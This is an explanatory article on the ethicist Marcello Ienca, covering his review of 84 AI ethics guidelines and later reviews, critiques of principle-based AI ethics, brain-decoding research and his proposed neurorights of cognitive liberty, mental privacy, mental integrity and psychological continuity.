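# Marcello Ienca on AI ethics guidelines and neurorights

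## Who Marcello Ienca is, and the ideas the work rests on

Marcello Ienca (born 1988) is Professor of Ethics of AI and Neuroscience at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He works on the rules that should govern artificial intelligence and neurotechnology, which covers devices and methods that record or alter nervous system activity. His two best-known publications are a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics guidelines, written with Anna Jobin and Effy Vayena, and a 2017 article with the bioethicist Roberto Andorno that proposed four human rights to protect the mind. AI ethics guidelines are legally non-binding documents in which organisations set out how people ought to build or use AI. Neurorights are rights that would protect the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology.

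### Career and advisory roles

Ienca studied philosophy and cognitive science in Rome, Berlin, New York and Leuven. He completed a doctorate in biomedical ethics at the University of Basel in 2018, a year after the neurorights article. He then worked at ETH Zurich as a postdoc and later a senior researcher, according to TUM's profile *Prof. Dr. Marcello Ienca*. In 2021 he was a visiting scholar at Oxford and founded the Intelligent Systems Ethics Group at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. TUM appointed him in 2023. For a time he held posts at both EPFL and TUM, according to EPFL's *CDH cohosts UNESCO consultation on neurotechnology ethics* (2024). By August 2025 he had given up the Lausanne group, according to TUM's *Marcello Ienca elected President of the International Neuroethics Society* (2025).

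He has also advised several international bodies that write rules for neurotechnology, and has helped draft some of the texts his scholarship discusses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, appointed him to its neurotechnology steering group in 2018, and he contributed to the guidelines it issued in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, chose him as one of 24 experts to draft its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. The group, which also included Andorno, began work in Paris on 22–26 April 2024, according to *The First Meeting of the Unesco Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2024).

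Ienca and the lawyer Eduardo Bertoni wrote an expert report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. *The Privacy and Data Protection Implication of the use of Neurotechnology* (Bertoni and Ienca, 2024) examines how the organisation's data protection treaty applies to brain recordings. Both men then served as experts on draft guidelines on the same subject. The responsible committee discussed the draft in June 2026 and planned to adopt it at its November meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). On 1 June 2026, Ienca began a two-year term as president of the International Neuroethics Society, a professional association for people who study the ethics of brain research (International Neuroethics Society, *New and returning appointees to the Board of Directors*, 2026).

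### Soft law and hard law

Hard law consists of legally binding rules, such as statutes and ratified treaties. For example, a state that ratifies Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, takes on a legal duty to protect personal data that computers process. Soft law consists of non-binding norms meant to persuade and guide, such as the OECD's 2019 guidelines on neurotechnology. A government or company that ignores those guidelines breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer.

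Soft law often explains how to apply hard law. For example, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026) interpret Convention 108 and its modernised version for neural data (recordings of brain or nerve activity). The guidelines would create no new legal duties, but their advice to collect neural data only for explicit and legitimate purposes restates a principle that already binds the parties to the treaty.

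In *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework*, a report for the Council of Europe, Andorno (2025) recommends starting with soft law. He argues that governments can agree on it quickly and that it gets countries used to common standards before they face enforceable ones. Binding instruments take years. The modernised treaty, Convention 108+, for example, dates from 2018 and had still not entered into force in June 2026, when it had 34 ratifications.

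Companies and governments also issued so many AI guidelines from 2016 on partly because guidelines are quick to produce. Machine learning was moving out of laboratories and into recruitment, lending, policing and social media, and hardly any statute dealt with it specifically. The European Union's AI Act became law only in 2024. A ministry could publish principles within months, before it knew what it wanted to legislate. For a company, a published code costs little and reassures customers, and it may persuade legislators to leave the industry alone, a tactic that critics call "ethics washing". Ienca describes the commercial interest more kindly in *Why we need Neuroethics*, an interview with his university, TUM. He argues that neurotechnology companies want to avoid another scandal like that of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited the data of millions of Facebook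 users. The same motive fits AI firms at least as well.

### How devices record, decode and change brain activity

Nerve cells communicate through brief electrical pulses, and recording devices detect those pulses or something that varies with them. Implants give the clearest signal. Surgeons place arrays of microelectrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where each electrode detects the firing of a few nearby cells. Devices outside the head require no surgery but receive a much noisier signal. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through small metal discs on the scalp. Magnetic scanners detect the weak magnetic fields this activity produces, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, an indirect sign of which regions are active.

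A recording has to be decoded before anyone can interpret it, so researchers train a machine-learning model on paired examples. A participant sees a sentence on a screen and tries to say it while the electrodes record. Since the researchers know the sentence, they can adjust the model step by step until its output for each stretch of signal comes close to the right sounds. The trained model must then decode new signals without being given the sentence.

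*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes such a system in daily use by a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts features of the recorded activity into a probability for each sound of English. A language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Because it favours plausible English, a fluent sentence on the screen may not be what the man meant to say. Brain signals shift slowly, so the software recalibrates itself in the background.

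These implants already work outside the laboratory. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS, has used one to communicate more than 1.9 million words over nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute, according to the news report *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). The technology is still experimental and needs a lot of equipment and specialist support. It also depends on attempted speech, so Harrell has to try to talk.

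In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) investigated whether implants can also decode inner speech, which a person only imagines saying. They worked with four people who had electrode arrays in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Three of the four imagined saying set sentences while a decoder produced text in real time. The team had trained the decoder on up to an hour of imagined sentences and on older recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate (roughly, the share of words that come out wrong) was 14, 24 and 33 percent for the three participants. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates ranging from 26 to 54 percent.

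In that test the experimenters told participants what to think, so Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that nobody had requested. One participant memorised a row of three arrows and reproduced it with a joystick, a task that encourages silent repetition of "up, right, up". Decoders using signals from a speech-related brain area could identify each arrow's direction better than chance. They could not when the participant saw a single arrow, although the hand movement was the same, so the signal probably came from silent words and not from planning the movement. Two other participants counted coloured shapes in a grid, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

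When the researchers asked participants to think open-ended thoughts, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder put out more words than when they asked them to clear their minds, but the sentences were largely gibberish. The team did not publish them because it could not tell how well they matched what the participants had actually thought. The team also showed two safeguards. Researchers can train a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and a user can lock and unlock an inner-speech decoder with a silently spoken keyword.

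The training method plausibly explains the gibberish. Jain (2026) points out in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* that a decoder would need to learn from recordings that pair brain activity with a person's spontaneous inner monologue, and no one can collect them. Jain used silent reading as a substitute, recording about 49 hours of EEG from one participant over about 240,000 word presentations. Decoding was reliably better than chance and kept improving as the training data grew, with no sign of levelling off, so today's error rates don't reliably predict later systems' performance.

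Systems without implants are less accurate, though they matter more for people who are not patients. The decoder in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* picked the right word from 50 possibilities 20 percent of the time, compared with 39.5 percent for an earlier system with an implant. In *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, Dolan (2026) reports a better result from magnetic scans. The model got an average of 29 percent of characters wrong in sentences that healthy volunteers had memorised and were typing. The volunteers were cooperating and carrying out an action that the model could follow.

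Bertoni and Ienca call "mind reading" a misleading label for brain decoding, which relies on statistical correlations between brain activity and mental states. They still regard neural data as a category of its own, partly because it can reveal the content of thoughts and intentions before they show in behaviour. The experiments support this for words that people rehearse silently or imagine on request, but it is still a prediction for spontaneous thought. Their report also defines a broader category, "mental data", as any data, neural or not, from which someone can infer a person's mental states. This may include eye movements, heart rate and tone of voice, which a law covering only brain recordings would leave out.

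Stimulation works in the opposite direction, using electrical or magnetic pulses to change how nerve cells fire. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in chosen areas of the brain, and a battery-powered generator similar to a pacemaker sends them electrical signals. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease and essential tremor, and researchers are studying it as a treatment for depression. Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery, because its magnetic pulses pass through the skull. Andorno warns that some procedures can alter a person's sense of self, intentionally or not, and that an attacker who hacked an implanted stimulator could cause psychological harm. Rules about who may see brain data would do little to prevent either.

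### Moral claims, treaty rights and constitutional rights

A human right is an entitlement that people have simply because they are human. It protects a basic interest, above all against the state. Writers on neurorights use the word "right" for things with very different legal force.

A moral claim is an argument about what people are entitled to, and its strength depends on the reasons for it, whatever the law provides. Ienca and Andorno made such a claim in 2017 when they proposed their four rights and urged lawmakers to adopt them. Privacy has already moved from moral claim to binding law. The United Nations proclaimed a right to it in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which was not a treaty. In 1966 the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights repeated the provision in almost the same words and bound the states that ratified it.

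A treaty right is one that states have promised each other to respect. The European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, has unusually strong enforcement. Anyone who believes a member state has violated a Convention right can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind states. Treaty rights can still have limits. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life but lets a state interfere when the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society, for instance to prevent crime.

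The Court can also apply old wording to new circumstances. In a 1978 judgment it called the Convention a "living instrument" that judges must read in the light of present-day conditions, but in 1986 it held that they cannot derive from the text a right that its drafters left out. Andorno concludes that the general right to privacy can already cover neural data. He still wants specific legislation, because court rulings may take years, can vary from court to court and typically settle only individual cases.

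A constitutional right is part of one country's highest law and binds that country's authorities. Chile is the usual example. Its constitution refers specifically to the protection of data on brain activity, and in 2021 Chile became the first country to legislate directly on such data, according to *What's on your mind?* in Privacy Laws & Business. A German with the same moral claim to protection cannot rely on Chile's constitution in Germany.

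In his work on both AI guidelines and rights for the mind, Ienca asks which norms should bind a technology before people have settled how to use it. He told TUM that with AI, society only reacted to technologies that already existed, whereas with neurotechnology it is acting in advance.

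## What 84 AI ethics guidelines agree on

By 2019, ministries, companies and professional bodies had issued so many AI ethics guidelines that it was hard to tell whether they agreed. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of these documents and counted the ethical principles in them. They reported an emerging global convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. They also reported "substantive divergence" over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice.

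### How the authors found and coded the documents

Organisations mostly publish guidelines on their own websites, and no database indexes them all. Ienca and his co-authors therefore did a scoping review, a systematic search that maps what a varied body of documents contains without grading their quality. They started with four web pages that collected links to AI policy documents, and found 27 eligible documents there. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", after logging out and deleting their cookies so that their search history would not shape the results. They followed every link in the first 30 results for each phrase and then screened the results down to the 200th, which added 28 documents. Citation chaining (following up the references in documents already found) added 17. They kept watching for new releases until 23 April 2019 and added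 12 more.

A document qualified if an institution had issued it, its title or description referred to AI or a related notion, and it took a moral position on what people should do. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Academic papers and laws did not qualify.

They then coded the documents, tagging passages with labels that they could group into themes and count. One researcher tagged all the relevant text, producing 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 codes into thirteen categories using the philosophical literature. They merged two categories into others with similar meanings, which left eleven.

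Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions nine, and intergovernmental or supranational bodies eight. Twenty-four documents addressed the issuer's own members or employees. The United States produced 21 documents and the United Kingdom 13, together about 40 percent of the total, followed by Japan with four. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations, and none of the documents came from China. Ienca and his co-authors see a power imbalance in these figures and worry that the debate neglects local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

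They also concede that their collection may be biased towards English. The bias is probably stronger than the list of five languages suggests, because all six Google search phrases were in English. A guideline in Greek could qualify, but they were likely to find it only if a link collection or another document led them to it.

### What convergence means

In the review, convergence means that more than half of the documents refer to the same principle. No principle appears in all 84.

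| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | safety, security, harm, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
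| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

The finding of convergence on five principles depends partly on the threshold, which was 43 of the 84 documents. Beneficence, the duty to do good, appeared in 41, so two more documents would have made it a sixth principle. Privacy met the threshold, but its count is much closer to that of beneficence than to that of responsibility.

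Each document counts once, so a joint statement by the leaders of the G7 counts as much as a blog post by the software company Unity. Three reports by the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, count separately, as do two editions of the same guidelines from the IEEE, the engineers' association.

The harder problem is that two documents can mention the same principle but recommend different things. Among the documents that specify what organisations should disclose, Jobin and colleagues cite a position paper by a Green working group in the EU as calling for source code, and a document by a group called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning as calling for explanations "in non-technical terms". Both count towards the 73 for transparency. Source code is no use to most people whose loan application a bank's software has rejected, and a bank can explain the rejection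 in plain words while keeping its code secret. Under trust, Jobin and colleagues even cite a guideline that warns against trusting AI too much.

*From What to How* (2019) raises the same doubt after comparing five sets of principles. It calls the emerging consensus fragile because the sets have gaps and use slightly different terms, so nobody can be sure that they mean the same thing. The 2019 figures therefore measure a shared vocabulary. They are still useful, because companies and governments evidently felt that they had to address fairness, while hardly any felt that way about solidarity.

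### Where the documents diverge

Jobin and colleagues did not treat the count as the whole result. They found that the documents diverge on all eleven principles in four respects:

- **Interpretation.** Some issuers take justice to mean software without unwanted bias. Others want respect for diversity, or a right to appeal against a decision.
- **Reasons.** Most documents present transparency as a way to reduce harm. Others value it for legal reasons or because it fosters trust, and a few connect it with democracy.
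- **Scope.** Depending on the document, responsibility falls on developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Issuers even disagree about whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a human is.
- **Implementation.** To achieve transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, whereas companies mostly suggest technical solutions.

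The split over how to implement the guidelines fits the interests of the organizations that issued them. A technical solution leaves a company in charge of its system, whereas an audit lets outsiders examine it.

Principles on the same list can also conflict. In the paper's main example, removing bias from an AI system may take ever larger and more diverse datasets, but respect for privacy and autonomy requires giving individuals more control over their data. Suppose a diagnostic program makes more mistakes with patients from a small minority because few of them appear in its training data. The obvious remedy is to collect more records from that minority. If the patients may refuse and many do, the program will keep making more mistakes with them. The hospital can't resolve this conflict using a guideline that lists fairness and privacy without ranking them.

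A similar conflict divides issuers who want to avoid harm whatever the benefits from those who accept some harm if the benefits outweigh it. "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" adds that any such weighing depends on whose well-being counts and who does the weighing.

Ienca and his co-authors were also concerned about the principles that few guidelines mentioned. They considered the neglect of sustainability particularly problematic because AI needs so much computing power and therefore energy. They concluded that organisations writing guidelines should also analyse the ethical issues and plan how to implement the guidelines. They thought global agreement might be desirable, but not if it meant sacrificing cultural and moral pluralism.

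### Later counts

Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, repeated the review for the Council of Europe with 116 documents. Transparency appeared in 101 of them and solidarity in 10, almost the same shares as in 2019. The same five principles each appeared in more than half of the documents, and again none appeared in all of them. Privacy rose from 56 to 64 percent, and beneficence appeared in exactly half of the documents. In 62 documents, the issuer explicitly called for promoting human rights or warned against violating them.

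This stability is weaker evidence than it looks. Ienca and Vayena used the 2019 list as one of their four starting collections and sorted what they found into the eleven categories from 2019, so a twelfth principle was unlikely to emerge. Their report therefore updates the 2019 review rather than independently replicating it. They supplemented their reading with an automated search that counted a theme as present if one of its keywords appeared at least once, so the search could not distinguish a recommendation from a warning.

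It widened the search by adding Spanish and Dutch and checking the websites of 45 leading AI companies, though it left out intergovernmental organisations. It found three documents from China and one each from Russia and Mexico, but still none from an individual African or South American country.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), a team from Porto Alegre in Brazil, later assembled and analysed 200 documents from 37 countries in *Worldwide AI ethics*. They questioned how representative the 2019 sample was, since it included no Latin American country. They also objected that earlier reviewers had not released their data in a form that would let others repeat the analysis, and they published their own data.

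They identified 17 principles. The most frequent ones resembled those of 2019, except that a group covering reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness joined the top five, at 78 percent. Much of that difference comes from labeling, because Jobin and colleagues had included safety and security under non-maleficence. In documents from Asia, accountability dropped to sixth place, behind a combined category of beneficence and non-maleficence.

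Corrêa and colleagues' review is not a fully independent test either. They drew their initial list of principles from earlier reviews, including the 2019 one, and about 65 percent of their documents date from 2017 to 2019, the same wave of guidelines. Their sample also had the familiar regional gaps, with seven documents from Latin America and one from Africa. They suspect that searching for "guidelines" leaves out part of the debate. By one count they cite, 17 of the African Union's 55 member states have data protection and privacy laws, which a search for AI guidelines would miss.

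Smaller reviews produced different rankings. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) summarises several reviews, including Thilo Hagendorff's comparison of 22 guidelines, in which accountability, fairness and privacy ranked highest, ahead of transparency. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 of their documents, according to Corrêa and colleagues. Transparency's first place in 2019 thus depends on the sample, but the top principles are largely the same across reviews.

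Publications from 2025 and 2026 often repeat the older counts. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), for instance, reports substantial convergence on transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, but takes this finding from earlier comparisons. It also describes quite different priorities among governments that use these same terms. The European approach puts human agency, privacy and non-discrimination first, US policy stresses innovation, market leadership and national security, and China's policy balances economic growth with social stability and security.

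UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is better evidence that the vocabulary has spread beyond rich countries. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) lists the Recommendation's ten principles. They cover all five from the 2019 review, as well as sustainability, which appeared in only 14 of the 84 documents.

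In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, while in 2024 alone, forms of "safe" occurred 687 times and "risk" 386 times.

The 2019 scheme counts "safety" as non-maleficence, so a company that never uses the word "ethics" can still score well on it. The shift in emphasis is therefore not necessarily a retreat from the principles of 2019, which were drawn from 84 documents including OpenAI's charter. The figures show how much emphasis can change while a count of principles stays the same.

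### Whether principles change anything

Some critics accept that the documents share principles but doubt that this matters. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) notes that the shared AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The medical principles have influenced doctors and hospitals, but Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks four conditions that medicine offers.

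Doctors have a common aim, the patient's health, and a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interests. AI companies owe that kind of duty to their shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to stricter standards. Ethics committees, codes of conduct and other tested methods help doctors apply principles to particular cases. Legal and professional bodies can hold a negligent doctor to account, while software developers generally have no licence that can be revoked.

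Mittelstadt also explains why agreement comes so easily. People hold conflicting but reasonable views of what "fairness" or "dignity" requires, but they can all sign the same guidelines because the wording is vague enough to hide the conflict. Developers then settle it as they see fit when they build a system.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls the principles meaningless because their terms are too contested or incoherent to apply, isolated because the industry and the education system largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences.

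Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, replies that Munn expects principles to work like rules. A rule settles a case, whereas people have to weigh principles against each other. Ratti compares principles to constitutional provisions, which give a general direction and leave communities to work out specific standards. This is a good answer to the charge that principles are meaningless, but it is less convincing on their lack of consequences, since courts usually enforce constitutions but not voluntary guidelines.

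*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before release. This would give vague principles some practical use, although the company would still write the principles and employ the auditors.

There is little evidence either way on whether guidelines have changed the systems companies build. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little sign that they have, but it relies on Mittelstadt, who argues from the structure of the industry and does not measure outcomes. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) offers a practical explanation for the gap between guidelines and practice, which is that frameworks rarely detail how to select training data, align a model with the intended values or monitor it after release.

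The Brazilian count supports that explanation, since only 2 percent of the 200 documents contained practical tools. Some of the same researchers later proposed one in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators use surveys to help estimate a system's likely impact, and the result determines which practical recommendations the developers receive. The team still describes the gap between principles and practice as an open problem.

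Jobin and colleagues noted that guidelines have had practical influence in some other fields, but they did not claim to have shown that guidelines work. They left open whether AI standards would affect individual practitioners, and they called translating principles into practice an important next step. Their view of the facts is close to Mittelstadt's. Their main disagreement is with Munn, because Ienca and Vayena consider guidelines useful as long as nobody treats them as a substitute for binding law.

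Legislation can supply some of the missing detail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats that the 84 documents did not agree on how to put any principle into practice, and then matches principles to statutes. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to mark synthetic content. A regulator can check compliance with these requirements, which is hardly possible with a bare commitment to transparency.

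## Four proposed rights for the mind

AI ethics guidelines mostly tell organisations how to behave, whereas a right gives the people affected a claim they can make regardless of what the organisation has promised. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, a 2017 article by Ienca and Andorno, argues that people will need such rights over their own brains and minds. It proposes four: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity.

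### The argument for new rights

People have always been able to keep a thought private by not expressing it, but Ienca and Andorno argue that neurotechnology is weakening this protection. In one experiment they cite, participants secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers inferred the choice from brain activity with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In another, software identified 45 volunteers with 94 percent accuracy from their brains' responses to acronyms such as FBI and DVD. Stimulation devices can also change what people feel and do. Ienca and Andorno concede that interrogators, lie detectors and psychoactive drugs threatened the mind long before neurotechnology did, but they consider the new methods more direct and precise.

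Ienca and Andorno next argue that existing human rights may not cover these threats. International human rights law does not mention neuroscience, and traditional privacy rules protect information outside the head, such as a letter or a medical file. A brain recording is harder to separate from the organ that produces it, which they call the "inception problem". People also normally protect their privacy by choosing what to disclose, but they cannot do this with signals they are unaware of.

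Finally, Ienca and Andorno point out that human rights have adapted to new technology before. In 1997, UNESCO's declaration on the human genome recognised a right not to know one's own genetic information. International bodies also adapted older rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, to genetic data. They conclude that neurotechnology will require lawmakers to reinterpret existing rights or even create new ones.

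The "or" in that conclusion is easy to overlook because the abstract presents all four rights as new. The article, however, treats mental integrity as an existing right that needs a broader reading. The second premise is the weakest, because a treaty can cover a technology without mentioning it. For instance, the right to respect for correspondence predates email but covers it.

### When a new right is justified

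Ienca and Andorno accept that rights inflation is a danger. If every desirable thing becomes a human right, people may start to regard all human rights as wishful thinking. They therefore adopt two existing tests. The philosopher James Nickel requires that a new right protect something very important against a common and serious threat. Its burdens must be justifiable and no larger than necessary, and most countries must be able to implement it. The international lawyer Philip Alston requires that a new right reflect a fundamental social value, fit existing human rights law without merely repeating it, be able to attract very broad international consensus, and be precise enough to create identifiable rights and duties.

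Ienca and Andorno state that their four rights meet the criteria, but they never test the rights against each criterion in turn. They defend cognitive liberty most explicitly, arguing that it avoids rights inflation because it underlies all other freedoms and so cannot be reduced to any of them. This resolves the worry about repetition but doesn't show that most governments would agree to the right or could enforce it.

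### Cognitive liberty and the employer's headset

Ienca and Andorno take their definition of cognitive liberty from the lawyer Jan Christoph Bublitz. It combines a right to alter one's own mental states with neurotechnology and a right to refuse such alteration. Their article deals only with refusal, so coercive use of neurotechnology violates the right.

The existing right nearest to cognitive liberty is freedom of thought. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states may not limit it at all, although they may limit how people manifest their beliefs. In *Common human rights challenges raised by different applications of neurotechnologies*, a 2021 report for the Council of Europe's bioethics committee, Ienca argues that in practice the law protects outward expressions of thought, such as practising a religion, better than unspoken thoughts and intentions. Cognitive liberty would protect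 thought before anyone expresses it.

Suppose a haulage company requires its drivers to wear an EEG headset that detects fatigue. Drivers who will lose their jobs if they refuse can hardly consent freely, so the requirement looks coercive. Freedom of thought is a less obvious defence, because the headset doesn't stop them from thinking whatever they like. Ienca mentions reports that state-backed facilities in China have already made brain monitoring compulsory for workers.

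However, tired lorry drivers kill people, and Ienca and Andorno do not say whether cognitive liberty should yield to road safety. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Ienca cites, holds that this liberty is not absolute and that any harm it does to society also matters. On her view, the company would at least have to explain why a camera that watches the drivers' eyelids would not be enough. The headset also affects mental privacy, because it picks up far more than fatigue and current devices can't separate the signals an employer needs from the rest in advance.

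### Mental privacy and evidence in court

The 2017 article proposes a right to mental privacy, which would protect any information about a person's brain that a neurodevice records and that circulates digitally. The right would cover conscious and unconscious signals, and both the neural activity and the recording of it. Anyone who obtained such information illegitimately, for example by copying someone's EEG files from a company's server, would violate the right even without touching the person's brain.

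Privacy law already provides much of this protection. Ienca and Andorno think data protection rules could in principle cover information decoded from the brain. Their proposed right to mental privacy adds protection while the information is still in the brain.

Ienca and Andorno accept limits on the right to mental privacy. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe wants to treat the skull as a "domain of absolute privacy" that not even a court order could override. Ienca and Andorno reply that privacy rights generally have limits and that many countries allow compulsory genetic tests to identify offenders. Since a brain scan is painless, they see good initial reasons to permit one without consent if a court has issued a warrant and there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime.

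The privilege against self-incrimination is a bigger obstacle to using brain data in court. In the United States, the authorities may compel a suspect to provide physical evidence, such as blood, but not testimony. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the evidence exists independently of the suspect's will, as blood samples and documents seized under a warrant do but answers to questions don't.

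Prosecutors might want the brain data a suspect's gaming headset stored on the night of a murder. A court could probably treat these recordings like seized documents. The case is harder if the police want to put a headset on the suspect and show pictures of the crime scene, because the brain's response may reveal a memory even though the suspect says nothing. Ienca and Andorno find it extremely difficult to give a clear answer and call for public debate. They warn that if such methods become reliable, people might keep their right to silence but lose the protection it was meant to give them. For now, the practical objection is stronger, since Ienca found little evidence in 2021 that brain data could reliably serve as testimony.

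### Mental integrity and the hijacked implant

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects physical and mental integrity. Ienca and Andorno think that lawyers understand the mental part too narrowly, as a matter of mental health and access to treatment. They want it to cover harmful interference with the brain, and they set three conditions for a violation:

1. Someone directly accesses and manipulates the person's neural signals.
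2. The person has not given informed consent.
3. The manipulation causes physical or psychological harm.

Mental integrity is closely related to bodily integrity, which protects people against unwanted interference with their bodies. The two overlap because the brain is part of the body. In his Council of Europe report, Ienca calls a sharp line between them untenable and prefers an approach that protects the whole person.

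An attacker who takes over a deep brain stimulator and turns up the current until the patient is injured meets all three conditions. Ienca and Andorno also worry about a criminal who overrides the signals from a brain-controlled wheelchair. That could be terrifying and dangerous, but it may not meet the first condition, because the criminal manipulates the wheelchair and not necessarily the brain.

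Ienca and Andorno sort the effects of a hijacked brain implant under three rights. Stealing information violates mental privacy, and stopping the stimulation or damaging tissue violates mental integrity. They place changes in emotion or impulse control under psychological continuity, because an attacker could cause these without violating the other two rights. Oddly, they also place induced pain there, although pain is surely a harm and so seems to belong under mental integrity.

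A human right would also add little to the case against the attacker, since hacking an implant to injure someone is a crime under ordinary law. The right would matter more if the attacker worked for a government, or if a government failed to require secure implants.

Ienca and Andorno leave open whether the right to mental integrity may have exceptions. They cite philosophers who would force persistent violent offenders to undergo treatment that made them more moral, if it were safe and effective.

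### Psychological continuity and a changed personality

The right to psychological continuity protects a person's identity and habitual thoughts, preferences and choices against changes that others make to the underlying brain activity without consent. Unlike the right to mental integrity, it can be violated without harm. In one experiment that Ienca and Andorno cite, magnetic stimulation of a brain region temporarily made participants more positive towards criticism of their country. Doing this to people secretly might not injure them, but it would violate their psychological continuity.

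The European Court of Human Rights has already derived a right to personal identity from the right to private life. Ienca and Andorno doubt that this right goes far enough. In their view, existing personality rights protect people's freedom to turn their mental states into action, but brain stimulation can alter the mental states themselves.

Treatment for a disease is a difficult case because the change may be a side effect of something the patient wanted. In a study of patients with deep brain stimulators, more than half described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. One said, "I feel like a robot". An adult who knew of this risk and accepted it has no claim under the 2017 definition, which covers only changes made without consent.

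Ienca and Andorno see a possible violation if the patient is a child who finds the change disturbing, but whose legal representatives refuse to have the device removed because it relieves the symptoms. Their definition is less helpful with an adult who would never have accepted the new personality beforehand but is happy with it afterwards. The right requires consent, but the article doesn't say whether the earlier or the later wishes should count.

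This right may have limits too. Ienca and Andorno urge extreme caution, but they mention that society might tolerate induced personality changes in dangerous repeat offenders, who could then avoid life in prison. They do not call any of their four rights absolute.

### Emotions inferred from typing or voice

Software can infer that an employee is anxious from typing rhythm or tone of voice. The 2017 definition of mental privacy doesn't cover this, because no neurodevice is involved. Ienca later widened the definition in his Council of Europe report to cover information about mental states however someone obtains it, which would include the employee's anxiety. The report uses a separate term, "neuroprivacy", for the protection of neural data. For example, a scan showing protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease reveals something about the brain but nothing about the patient's thoughts.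 But the report's glossary still defines mental privacy in terms of brain data, so the boundary was not yet settled in 2021.

The broader definition makes more sense for the employee, who has the same interest in hiding anxiety from an employer whether the evidence comes from a headset or a keyboard. But it weakens the original argument that brain data need special protection because of how people obtain them. It also covers a great deal, since almost any message reveals something about its sender's mood.

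Ienca and the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri have developed the concept of mental data, which addresses this problem through data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data, including information recorded from the brain. It protects health data more strictly, and an EU advisory body has said that this category includes information about emotional capacity. However, Ienca notes that the rules for medical devices do not apply to consumer headsets, so it is unclear whether their recordings count as health data. A brain signal recorded by a video game headset could therefore have weaker protection than the same signal recorded in a hospital.

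Ienca and Malgieri propose a "Mental Data Protection Impact Assessment". An organisation that processes mental data would have to describe the processing and the logic of its technology, show that the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and assess and reduce the risks to people's rights. If an audit found that a different algorithm would lower the risk, the organisation would have to reconsider its design. The assessment would put the burden on the company that infers anxiety from typing, and the EU could introduce it without recognising any new human right.

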